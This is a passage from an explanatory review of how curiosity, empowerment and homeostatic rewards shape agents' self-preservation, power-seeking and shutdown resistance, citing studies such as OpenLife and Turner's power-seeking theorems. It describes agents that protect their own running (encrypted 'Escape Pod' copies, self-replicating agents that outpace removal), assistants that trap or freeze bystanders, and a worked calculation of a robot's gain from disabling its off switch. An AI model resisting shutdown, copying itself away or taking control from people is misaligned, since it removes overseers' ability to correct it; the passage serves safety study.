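and death is worth 0, so it avoids dying. If it earns −0.1 at every step, the rest of its run is worth −10, and death is the better choice. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, it never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if some other action is worth more than nothing. With negative rewards, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

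This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which behavior is best. Subtracting 0.2 per step lowers the value of every endless run by 20, so their ranking stays the same. But the value of death stays at 0, and the endless runs fall below it, so dying becomes better than any of them.

The proofs cover only actions that are certain to kill the agent. An agent that usually receives a reward of 0.1 per step may still risk death for a larger immediate reward. A 10% risk of dying lowers its expected future reward by 0.99, so it would take any action with that risk if the action brought an immediate reward of more than 1.09 instead of the usual 0.1.

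Ordinary learning software has the same feature. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), standard practice is to treat the value after termination as zero, which makes ending a run look too bad when rewards are positive and too good when they are negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, includes one for this bias. The agent can alternate between two states or move to a third that ends the run. Every step earns +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. A program with a built-in bias towards ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

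The sign of the reward also affects trained agents, which have limited computing power. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examined agents that learn by copying demonstrations and get their reward from a network that scores how good the copy is. When that reward was always negative, an agent tended to end each run as soon as it could, and it failed to learn tasks in which a run could end in several ways.

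For self-motivated agents, the sign often follows from how the designer writes the formula.

- Prediction error, information gain and empowerment are never negative, so an agent that values an ending at zero has a reason to avoid it.
- A reward for familiar situations can go either way. If it equals the probability of the current situation, say 0.6, an endless run is worth 60 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the designer uses the natural logarithm of that probability instead, the reward is −0.51 and the same run is worth −51.
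- Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has minus a probability as its score. Their agents go on receiving observations after death, so this does no harm. If death ended the run at zero, the same formula would make the agent seek it, and adding 1 to the score would cure it.

Martin and colleagues also studied agents that have to learn how dangerous their world is. An agent can't learn from its own death, so everything it experiences is evidence of safety. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to a safe world and an otherwise identical one with a 10% chance of death at each step. After it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls from 50% to 11%, whichever world it is in. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying shrinks to zero along the path it follows. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it has never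 jumped. A robot with one long life would have the same problem unless it could also learn from other robots' accidents.

They suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. The rewards would make an agent prefer death, so it would destroy itself once it was capable enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something more dangerous. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard. It would need a safe way to end its run, but it would have no reason to choose that over a dangerous one, such as crashing through a window.

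### Switching off a hungry robot

Homeostatic reward has two versions: the negative of the drive and the reduction in the drive. They lead to the same behaviour in a run that never ends, but not in one that can end. The next few lines illustrate why, assuming the ending has a value of zero. This illustration is not a published result.

Let D₀ be the drive now and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on the drives that follow. With the negative drive as the reward,

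value of going on = −(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This can't be above zero, and it equals zero only if every later drive is zero. An ended run therefore gets the same value as one in which every drive stays satisfied forever.

With drive reduction as the reward, the total is the one given in the section on homeostasis:

value of going on = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The subtracted term is a weighted average of the future drives. If every future drive equalled D₀, the average would also be D₀ and the total would be zero, the same as for ending the run. The agent therefore values ending the run the same as continuing with its present need unchanged forever. It prefers to continue only if it expects its future needs to be smaller, on this weighted average, than its present need.

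The table works this out for a discount factor of 0.99. Switching off is worth 0 in every case.

| The robot's situation | Drive now | Average future drive | Going on, negative drive | Going on, drive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, on its way to the charger | 5 | 2 | −200 | +3 |
| Just charged, expecting normal use | 1 | 2 | −200 | −1 |
| Balanced, expecting no disturbance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

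The version with the negative drive favours switching off in both ordinary situations. With drive reduction, the robot avoids the off switch when it is hungry and expects to eat, and seeks it when it is comfortable. No animal behaves like this, because animals did not evolve to treat death as having zero value.

A designer can avoid these results by giving death its own value. If death counts as a drive of 50 forever, its value is −5,000 in the version with the negative drive, and the robot will tolerate a great deal to stay on. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions an interpretation in which the drive reflects an animal's chances of survival, which would be one principled way to choose the number. Whoever chooses it decides how strongly the robot preserves itself. Designers who keep the software's default are also making this choice,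 though probably few of them notice.

### Bodies that can die

Other designs make survival a central feature. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, presents a "self-preserving agent" as a proof of principle that a system can keep itself alive without a reward signal. Its model of the world includes its own body, and the body has "death-states" from which the agent can't return. For each plan, the agent works out where and when it will end up, both in the world and in its body. It then compares plans by their valence:

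valence = empowerment after the plan − empowerment before it

In the flat, counting one step ahead, going from the kitchen to the hall has a valence of +1 bit, and falling down the stairs from the study has a valence of −1.58 bits. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), a summary of a talk by Ringstrom, gives the example of losing a passport. The traveller's panic corresponds to a sudden collapse in empowerment, because the traveller can no longer attend events or get home.

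A death state has zero empowerment, so no plan that ends in one can score well. The agent has no reward in the usual sense of a number summed over time, but it computes a score for each plan and picks the plan with the highest. It therefore has the same incentives as other agents that seek empowerment.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, developed the planning method further. Their example is a simulated honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, find a key to a mountain door, and drink from a lake before it dies of thirst. For each goal, the agent maximises the probability κ of reaching it without breaking a constraint, such as staying alive:

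κ(now) = chance of succeeding at this step + chance of neither succeeding nor failing × κ(next step)

An agent guided by κ alone would protect its life only as a means to its goal. If the only route to the goal carried a 40% risk of death, the agent would take it, because staying at home would give it no chance of success. Ringstrom and Schrater propose using empowerment to choose goals, which would give the agent a reason to reconsider such a trip.

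The planner in this example starts with a model of its world. Ringstrom presents the approach as a basis for agents that learn throughout their lives, both in the title of the 2022 paper and in a later workshop abstract, *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, but this is still only a proposal.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, want designers to make agents mortal because they think mortality would make the agents kinder. A mortal agent has to keep its body in balance. It can't foresee every threat, so its best protection is broad control over its future, which they formalise as empowerment over a long horizon. Other agents can increase or reduce that control, so the agent has a reason to keep them capable, and over time it may come to treat them as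 part of itself.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that such an agent would care about people because they are useful to it, since people may take away more of its control than they provide. In a simulation that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, agents that could see a partner's needs helped only when the experimenters made those needs part of each agent's own drive. This result supports writing other people's needs into the objective, but it doesn't support the idea that mortality would be enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues have not built such an agent, and they concede that one might resist shutdown or correction.

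### Agents that pay for their own computing

Some developers build agents that must pay their own running costs to survive. Conway's Automaton is an open-source template for such an agent. According to the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless, the program monitors its own wallet, cuts its spending when the balance is low, and stops running when the balance reaches zero.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence.

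1. A sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by closing its account.
2. The agent covers its own costs, but whoever controls its server can still stop it.
3. The agent copies itself to new servers faster than anyone can remove the copies.
4. The agent also rewrites its own tools and code as conditions change.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers its spending on model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention one system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, and another that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. These are different systems, and one week of earnings isn't enough evidence that an agent can keep covering its costs.

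Qu and colleagues find limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Their main figure, a success rate of 2.5% on freelance projects, dates from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. The parts needed for the higher levels exist separately, including wallets that software can control and computing services that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues present the complete system as a near-term possibility.

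*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed trial so far, in which six language-model agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every call to the model reduced an agent's budget, and running out counted as death. The agents started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to continue once it was gone. The researchers then introduced a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought a book of essays by one of the agents for $5, the equivalent of eight hours of that income.

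These agents received no numerical reward for staying alive. They learned by rewriting their own notes and instructions, and the pressure to survive came from the budget and from how Masumori and colleagues described them. The software's standard instructions told the agents not to have their own goals or pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed that clause and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, but the researchers changed other things during the run and can't say how much of the increase came from the new description.

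The agents took steps to stay in existence. They set up an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group must agree that an agent's host machine has died before an encrypted copy may move elsewhere. They also saved money, waited and changed strategy as their budgets fell. Masumori and colleagues saw no harmful escalation, seizure of resources or attempt to get around containment. That is mildly reassuring, but people were watching and could halt any agent, and the allowance meant none of them had to choose between causing harm and running out of money. The researchers never offered an agent something it was working towards in exchange for shutting down, so we can't tell from the trial whether survival was a goal for these agents, a means to other goals, or a role their instructions had given them.

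## Whether these objectives lead to power over people

A robot that avoids the stairs to keep itself running does not harm its owner. Power-seeking is more worrying because one party often gains power by taking it from another. The argument for expecting a self-motivated agent to gain power over people has four premises.

1. Its objective rewards control.
2. Control over people, or over resources that people also use, raises the reward.
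3. The trained agent really pursues the objective, and over a long horizon.
4. The agent is able to act on it.

The argument needs all four, and curiosity, empowerment and homeostasis differ in which ones they satisfy.

### How each drive fits the argument

Only empowerment rewards control directly. For curious and homeostatic robots, control is an instrumental goal. The key to a locked room is useful to a curious robot only until it has learned what is inside. A homeostatic robot has reason to secure its charger, but gains little from further control once its power supply is safe.

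An owner can lower a robot's empowerment by getting in its way. Suppose the owner stops half of the robot's attempts to leave the hall, whichever door it tries. The robot's next location then reveals its choice only half the time, so its one-step empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. It could regain the lost bit by keeping the owner away. An obedient owner adds to the robot's empowerment. If the robot could speak and the owner reliably fetched whichever of eight objects it named, each request would provide 3 bits. But the formula gives people no special weight, so a robot occupied with its television remote might ignore its owner until the owner tried to take the remote away.

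Curiosity creates almost the opposite incentive, because obedient people are easy to predict and so give a curious agent less intrinsic reward. The agent has more reason to seek access to people than control over them, and might, for instance, follow them around or provoke them. It would gain from power over someone mainly when that person kept it away from things it could learn about. People matter to a homeostatic agent only if they affect its internal variables, as an owner does by unplugging its charger.

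An agent trained on a formula may not pursue what the formula describes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained on empowerment might likewise learn to pursue something that only happened to occur alongside control during training.

The time horizon also matters, because gaining influence over a household or a company takes a long time, and most empowerment agents count only the control they have within a few steps. Such an agent can still plan far ahead to reach a place where it will have a lot of short-term control.

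Empowerment also has a ceiling of n log₂ k bits for k actions and n steps, because observations can't carry more information about an agent's actions than the actions contain. With four moves and one step, the ceiling is 2 bits. The robot already reaches this in the hall, so power over people couldn't increase its empowerment unless it gave the robot new actions. Over three steps, the ceiling is 6 bits and the robot has only 2.58 in the flat, so it would gain from having more things to move or command. A designer can therefore weaken the incentive by keeping the horizon short and the list of actions small, but an agent that can send any message has an enormous number of actions.

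The agents that researchers have trained purely on empowerment act in small simulated worlds and couldn't take power over anyone. Language-model agents can do far more, but the ones in the OpenLife trial, for example, received no numerical reward. None of the examples so far has both the drive that best fits the argument and the abilities the argument requires.

### Why power helps with most goals

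Curious and homeostatic agents would seek power only as a means to something else. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of why power might be useful for most goals. They define the power of a state as the average value an agent could achieve from there, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

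R is a reward function that assigns a number to every state, and V\*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect under R, starting from s. E averages over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One way leads to its off switch, and the other leads to a corridor with three rooms, where it can stay in any room. Each place has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and γ is so close to 1 that only the robot's final location matters. Being off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, while the corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

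Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument, which doesn't require the rewards to be random. If a reward function makes being off the best result, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms makes that room the best result. Every reward function that makes being off best therefore has a counterpart that makes the corridor best, so being off can't be best in a majority of cases. With three rooms and four different rewards, being off is best in a quarter of the possible arrangements, and with 999 rooms it would be best in one in a thousand.

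Their theorems extend this to more complicated worlds. An action tends to be optimal when the options it leaves open include a copy of those left open by another action. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run also tends to avoid ending up in any particular state, such as being off. In their example from the video game *Pac-Man*, going left leads straight to a ghost and ends the game, while other directions leave thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

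The proofs cover optimal agents that can observe everything in a world with a finite number of states. "Most" refers to the possible ways of rearranging rewards, not to the rewards that engineers are likely to choose. Even in this setting, seeking POWER is not always optimal. In one example, a route that leaves three final states within reach has a POWER of 3/4, while a more direct route to only two of them has a POWER of 2/3, but the direct route is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

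Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they don't yet have a formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

### When control is the reward itself

No such argument is needed for an agent rewarded for empowerment, because control is already its goal. Empowerment also measures control differently from POWER. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, and give an example in which its value alternates between odd and even horizons. In another example, the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently from one state, but from a second state its choice of stop restricts its choice of destination. Both states have the same empowerment, but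 POWER is usually higher in the first. These are good reasons to prefer POWER as a definition of power, but an agent trained on empowerment will still pursue empowerment despite the measure's flaws.

The theorems provide less evidence about curiosity and homeostasis than they seem to. They assume that each state has a fixed reward, but the curiosity reward for a place falls as the agent learns about it. The state could be defined to include the agent's memory, but many rearrangements of the reward would then reward the agent for what it already knows, which is not curiosity. Rearranging a homeostatic reward could similarly produce a robot that prefers an empty battery. When the reward formula is known, calculating what it favours is more informative than counting its rearrangements.

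### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that discussions of power-seeking conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

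That is a good objection to assuming that an agent will pursue any useful means at any cost. But the restraint in his example comes from his other values. An agent rewarded only for empowerment has been given no other values, so something else has to limit how much power it seeks, such as the ceiling set by its horizon and actions.

He also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their goals so badly. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but an answer is weak evidence of how a system would act. It is also not evidence about a robot that learned from an empowerment formula and never learned any ethics.

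His remaining objections concern the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorems show many agents would avoid shutdown, which matters if an agent is already trying to disempower people, but give no reason to think it would try. More POWER is just as useful to an agent that aims to benefit humanity or save the whales. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, he adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

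Part of this objection still applies when control is the reward. The agent is rewarded for controlling its own observations, so someone still has to show that dominating people would increase that control. Gallow's point also applies, because a person who responds to the robot in many different ways gives it more bits of control than one who can't respond at all.

One of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the off state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but can never leave the network. The symmetry argument then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would enter it, the problem has an easy solution. If they would not, because its states are all much alike, then counting states is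 a poor guide to how agents behave.

This is a serious problem for applying the theorems to agents with ordinary goals, but an empowerment agent's reward does count distinguishable states. If Dreamland had 1,024 states and the agent could pick any of them at each step, its empowerment there would be 10 bits, and it might well go in and stay. A homeostatic agent would also have no reason to leave if its needs were met there. A curious agent would have little reason to enter, because it would soon have nothing left to learn.

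Dreamland would be an inexpensive safeguard against an empowerment agent, but a real version would run on a computer that somebody could unplug. An agent with a long horizon would have a reason to protect that computer and its electricity supply. Dreamland could therefore leave the agent with reason to control fewer things, but it would make controlling those things more important to the agent.

Finally, Thorstad argues that we can't learn much about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he didn't get his values by chance. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. An AI that learned its values from reasonable training wouldn't have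 random values either.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and partly defends the power-seeking argument. Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, not to predict that real agents will have them. He argues that if seeking power is the default, developers will find it hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency. How much this worries someone depends on how reliable they think training is, and Tarsney says he is unsure. This dispute about default power-seeking doesn't arise for agents rewarded for empowerment.

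### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney wanted a more general result than Turner and colleagues had, one that doesn't assume the agent adds up rewards over time. He describes an agent's power by the lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. His agent assigns a utility to each outcome and picks the lottery with the highest average utility. The utilities are random, with no outcome given special treatment, no assignment ruled out, and zero chance that the agent values everything equally.

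He then compares two options, A and B, under four definitions of what it means for A to give more power.

| What A offers compared with B | How likely the random agent is to choose A |
|---|---|
| All of B's lotteries and some others | More likely than B |
| All of B's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Almost certain |
| A copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and some others | At least as likely as B |
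| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each lottery in every direction | More likely than B |

Survival usually fits the first row, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could roughly reproduce that lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's power either, because the agent can always ignore it. When A offers room for improvement in every direction, the agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get A.

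But many pairs of options fit none of the rows, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. Under option A, the agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other three with equal probability. Under option B, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster scores 1 with A and 5/6 with B, so it prefers A. An agent that cares about only one outcome scores 1/3 with A and 1/2 with B, so it prefers B. We therefore can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing which kind of agent it is.

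This limit does not apply when power is the reward, because the formula assigns every option a value. Option A has an empowerment of 0.42 bits and option B has 0.21 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment chooses A. Such an agent is more predictable than those Tarsney considers, at least if it estimates its empowerment accurately.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any utility function would prefer to have such power, unless it already expects a very good outcome or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. His results predict much less in a world with many powerful parties, where even the strongest has no hope of getting close to absolute power. The exception also matters for empowerment, because an agent that can choose any outcome with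 certainty has the highest empowerment, in bits, possible for that set of outcomes.

Another of Tarsney's caveats, that one party's power doesn't always reduce another's, applies fully to empowerment agents. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because one person can get their way only if the others can't prevent it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens when a machine is involved.

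### Assistants and bystanders

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to a bystander when an assistant learns to help someone else. Each of their simulated worlds is a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. The assistant can move the boxes.

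One version of the assistant learned from a reward for the user's empowerment and another from a reward for helping with the user's inferred goal. Neither reward included the bystander. Yang and colleagues estimated a person's empowerment by how much that person's first move helped predict where they would be three steps later. They compared the bystander's total empowerment over a run with the total when the assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander's total was lower than with the random assistant, in 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

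| What the assistant could do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

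Rewarding empowerment did less harm than rewarding help with a goal in every row, although the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-helping assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and so froze the bystander. The empowerment reward was already calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so the assistant trained on it had less reason to freeze the bystander. The result may also have a simpler cause, since a random assistant with the power to freeze will sometimes use it, which makes that baseline easier to beat.

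That choice of comparison also affects the other results. A random assistant keeps shifting boxes and will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as causing a loss. Comparing against an assistant that did nothing would have been a better way to judge harm. The layout generator also placed boxes around the user by design, so the percentages don't estimate how often such harm would occur in a real home or office.

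The experiment is still good evidence that increasing one agent's control in a crowded space can reduce another's, and that an assistant can cause this reduction without being rewarded for it. It is only indirect evidence about power-seeking, because the assistant was increasing another agent's empowerment, not its own.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts where they tested this, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change it significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so someone has to decide how much each person's control should count. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

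### Control in a game

Empowerment can also grow when no one else is present to lose it. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found that players' empowerment rose steadily as they played Crafter, the survival game that Keller and colleagues used to test world models.

One would expect measured empowerment to rise for any player who gets better at the game. A player with a pickaxe can dig through stone, so more of their actions have distinct effects. But the player may have wanted the pickaxe to find diamonds, to stay alive or just to see what it did, so the rise doesn't show that they were seeking control.

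It doesn't show power over people either. Crafter has no other players, so nobody else loses anything when the player gains. The number of bits also doesn't identify what the player controls, since choosing where to dig and giving someone orders could each yield three bits. To learn about power over people, an experimenter has to add others to the world and measure what they lose, as Yang and colleagues did.

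Yang and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to reward the assistant in their 25-square grid for its own empowerment and measure the loss to both people. They also did not test curious or homeostatic assistants, horizons longer than three steps, people who change their behaviour after being blocked, or assistants that keep learning after the measurement. Whether an agent with one of these drives would take power over people therefore remains a matter of argument, even in a grid this small.

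### Rewarding people's power instead

A designer could reward an agent for the control that people have, rather than for its own control, which may be dangerous. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose this as an alternative to giving AI systems ordinary goals. The reward is still intrinsic because it doesn't depend on a task score. The agent considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each of them, without trying to guess what the person wants.

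Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of desirable properties. With their suggested setting, one person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where g runs over the possible goals and C(g) is the probability that the person achieves g, with a discount for delay. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because each goal contributes only 1/4. Ordinary empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases. The squaring gives the robot a reason to make people's choices reliable.

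The robot then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the weakest:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−I)

Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so that P is 0. If the robot took away one person's last bit and raised the other's power to 10 bits, P would fall just below 0. No increase for one person could make up for the other's loss. This is a stricter rule than the plain sum that Yang and colleagues tested. (The strictness is adjustable, and with a weaker setting a large enough gain could compensate.)

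Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in simple situations. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. For someone who chooses fairly but not perfectly rationally (a rationality setting of 2 in their model), the best menu has about six options. The robot would also ask people to confirm their orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, acting at once gives a discounted success rate of 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly because of the delay. The robot would also tend to make binding promises, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

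These predictions depend on the robot having a good model of people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but false model, so that the robot believes people can achieve things they can't. The robot might also deceive people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. Somebody also has to decide which goals to include and who counts as a person.

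A deeper problem is that the instrumental argument still applies when the robot is not directly rewarded for its own control, because it may need power to increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They question whether this would be a problem as long as people's power also grew. It would be a problem if the robot's model of people turned out to be wrong, because by then people might no longer be able to correct the robot.

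The only experiment in the two papers is small. Heitzig and Potham put one robot and one simulated human in a grid with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This shows that the reward can produce helpful behaviour when a person's path is blocked and nobody else is affected. Because only one person was present, the experiment couldn't test the rule that protects the weakest, and it gave the robot no opportunity to gain power by taking it from the human. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and predicts that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it.

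## Whether these agents resist shutdown and correction

The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe would accept one form of control and resist another, so "resisting shutdown" should be divided into separate behaviours. An agent can avoid situations that end its run, interfere with the mechanism that stops it, or act to prevent changes to its program and drives. These behaviours require very different abilities.

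### What each kind of resistance requires

The simplest form of resistance is avoiding situations that lead to shutdown. An agent that learns by trial and error can pick this up just from collecting less reward after some choices than after others. Suppose a robot's intrinsic reward is above zero at every step, and its owner usually switches it off in the bedroom. The robot will learn to avoid the bedroom without any notion of what a switch is. But it can learn this only from shutdowns after which it starts again, as in repeated training runs.

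An agent can interfere with its off switch only if it has an action that affects the switch and some way to connect that action with running for longer. A trial-and-error learner can find this connection by accident. For example, a robot might knock its remote control under the sofa, run all afternoon because nobody can switch it off, and later knock the remote there again. An agent that plans ahead needs a world model that includes the remote, the person holding it, and what happens when that person presses the button.

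Resisting a change of drive is the most demanding kind of resistance, because the agent has to predict what it would do after the change and score that future by its current drive. Ordinary trial and error can't teach it this, because once the owner has rewritten the drive, the old one is no longer used to score what happens. Ring and Orseau's idealised agents could resist such a change because their own programs were part of the worlds they reasoned about.

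In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) infers from his power-seeking theorems that an intelligent agent would very probably also resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. This inference assumes that the agent can foresee being corrected.

An agent that doesn't resist shutdown or correction may still fall short of what its operators need. For example, a robot that was indifferent to being turned off would have no reason to repair a broken off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent. Such an agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

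### An off switch measured in bits

Empowerment makes the incentive to disable a switch easy to calculate. (The figures here are an invented illustration and don't come from a published study.) Suppose the robot can bring about any of eight outcomes that it can tell apart, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Its owner then gets an off switch and presses it half the time, whatever the robot is doing. Afterwards the robot's record contains either the outcome it chose or a blank. A blank carries no information about its choice, so half the time all 3 bits get through and half the time none do:

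E = (1 − ½) × log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits

Information theorists call this an erasure channel. The robot would gain 1.5 bits by disabling the switch, an amount that depends on how the owner uses it.

| Who presses the switch, and when | Empowerment | Gain from disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, half the time at random | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| The owner, one time in ten at random | 2.7 bits | 0.3 bits |
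| The owner, only when the robot goes for one particular outcome | 3 bits | None |
| Only the robot | 3.17 bits | A loss of 0.17 bits |

If an owner always stops the robot for the same reason, a blank replaces one outcome, which leaves eight distinguishable results. A switch that only the robot can press adds a ninth. The formula therefore rewards the robot for having control over the switch, not for the switch being absent. The robot has less to gain from interfering when people stop it for consistent reasons that it can learn, but in an emergency they may have to stop it for a new reason.

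If a press is permanent, the random owner reduces the robot's expected total reward much more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot whose reward at each step is its empowerment has an expected total of 30 without the switch. With the switch, it receives 1.5 per step and has a 50% chance of stopping permanently after each step, so its expected total is only about 2.7.

A short horizon can remove the incentive to resist shutdown, but only if the horizon for measuring empowerment and the horizon for planning both end before the owner presses the switch. If empowerment counts three steps and the owner never presses it that soon, the robot has 3 bits of empowerment with or without the switch. But if the robot plans its route 20 steps ahead, it can foresee reaching a state in which all its actions have the same result. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and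 colleagues (2024) discuss a related safeguard, a timer that makes an agent prefer to shut down after a set period. They doubt that any period would be both long enough for useful work and short enough for safety.

The incentive also disappears if the robot's world model doesn't include the switch, because the robot then expects 3 bits either way. A continual learner may not stay ignorant of the switch, because a pause leaves traces, such as a clock that has jumped forward, and the robot could learn to predict the next pause. Some researchers have proposed making agents believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley and colleagues object that an agent might find out the truth, or that the false belief might lead to other beliefs that make it less capable.

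Whether curious and homeostatic robots avoid, ignore or seek the same off switch depends on what they expect to happen afterwards and on the sign of their reward, so no single number can describe how strongly they resist shutdown.

### Interruptions that leave no bias

An operator who often interrupts a learning agent may accidentally train it to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

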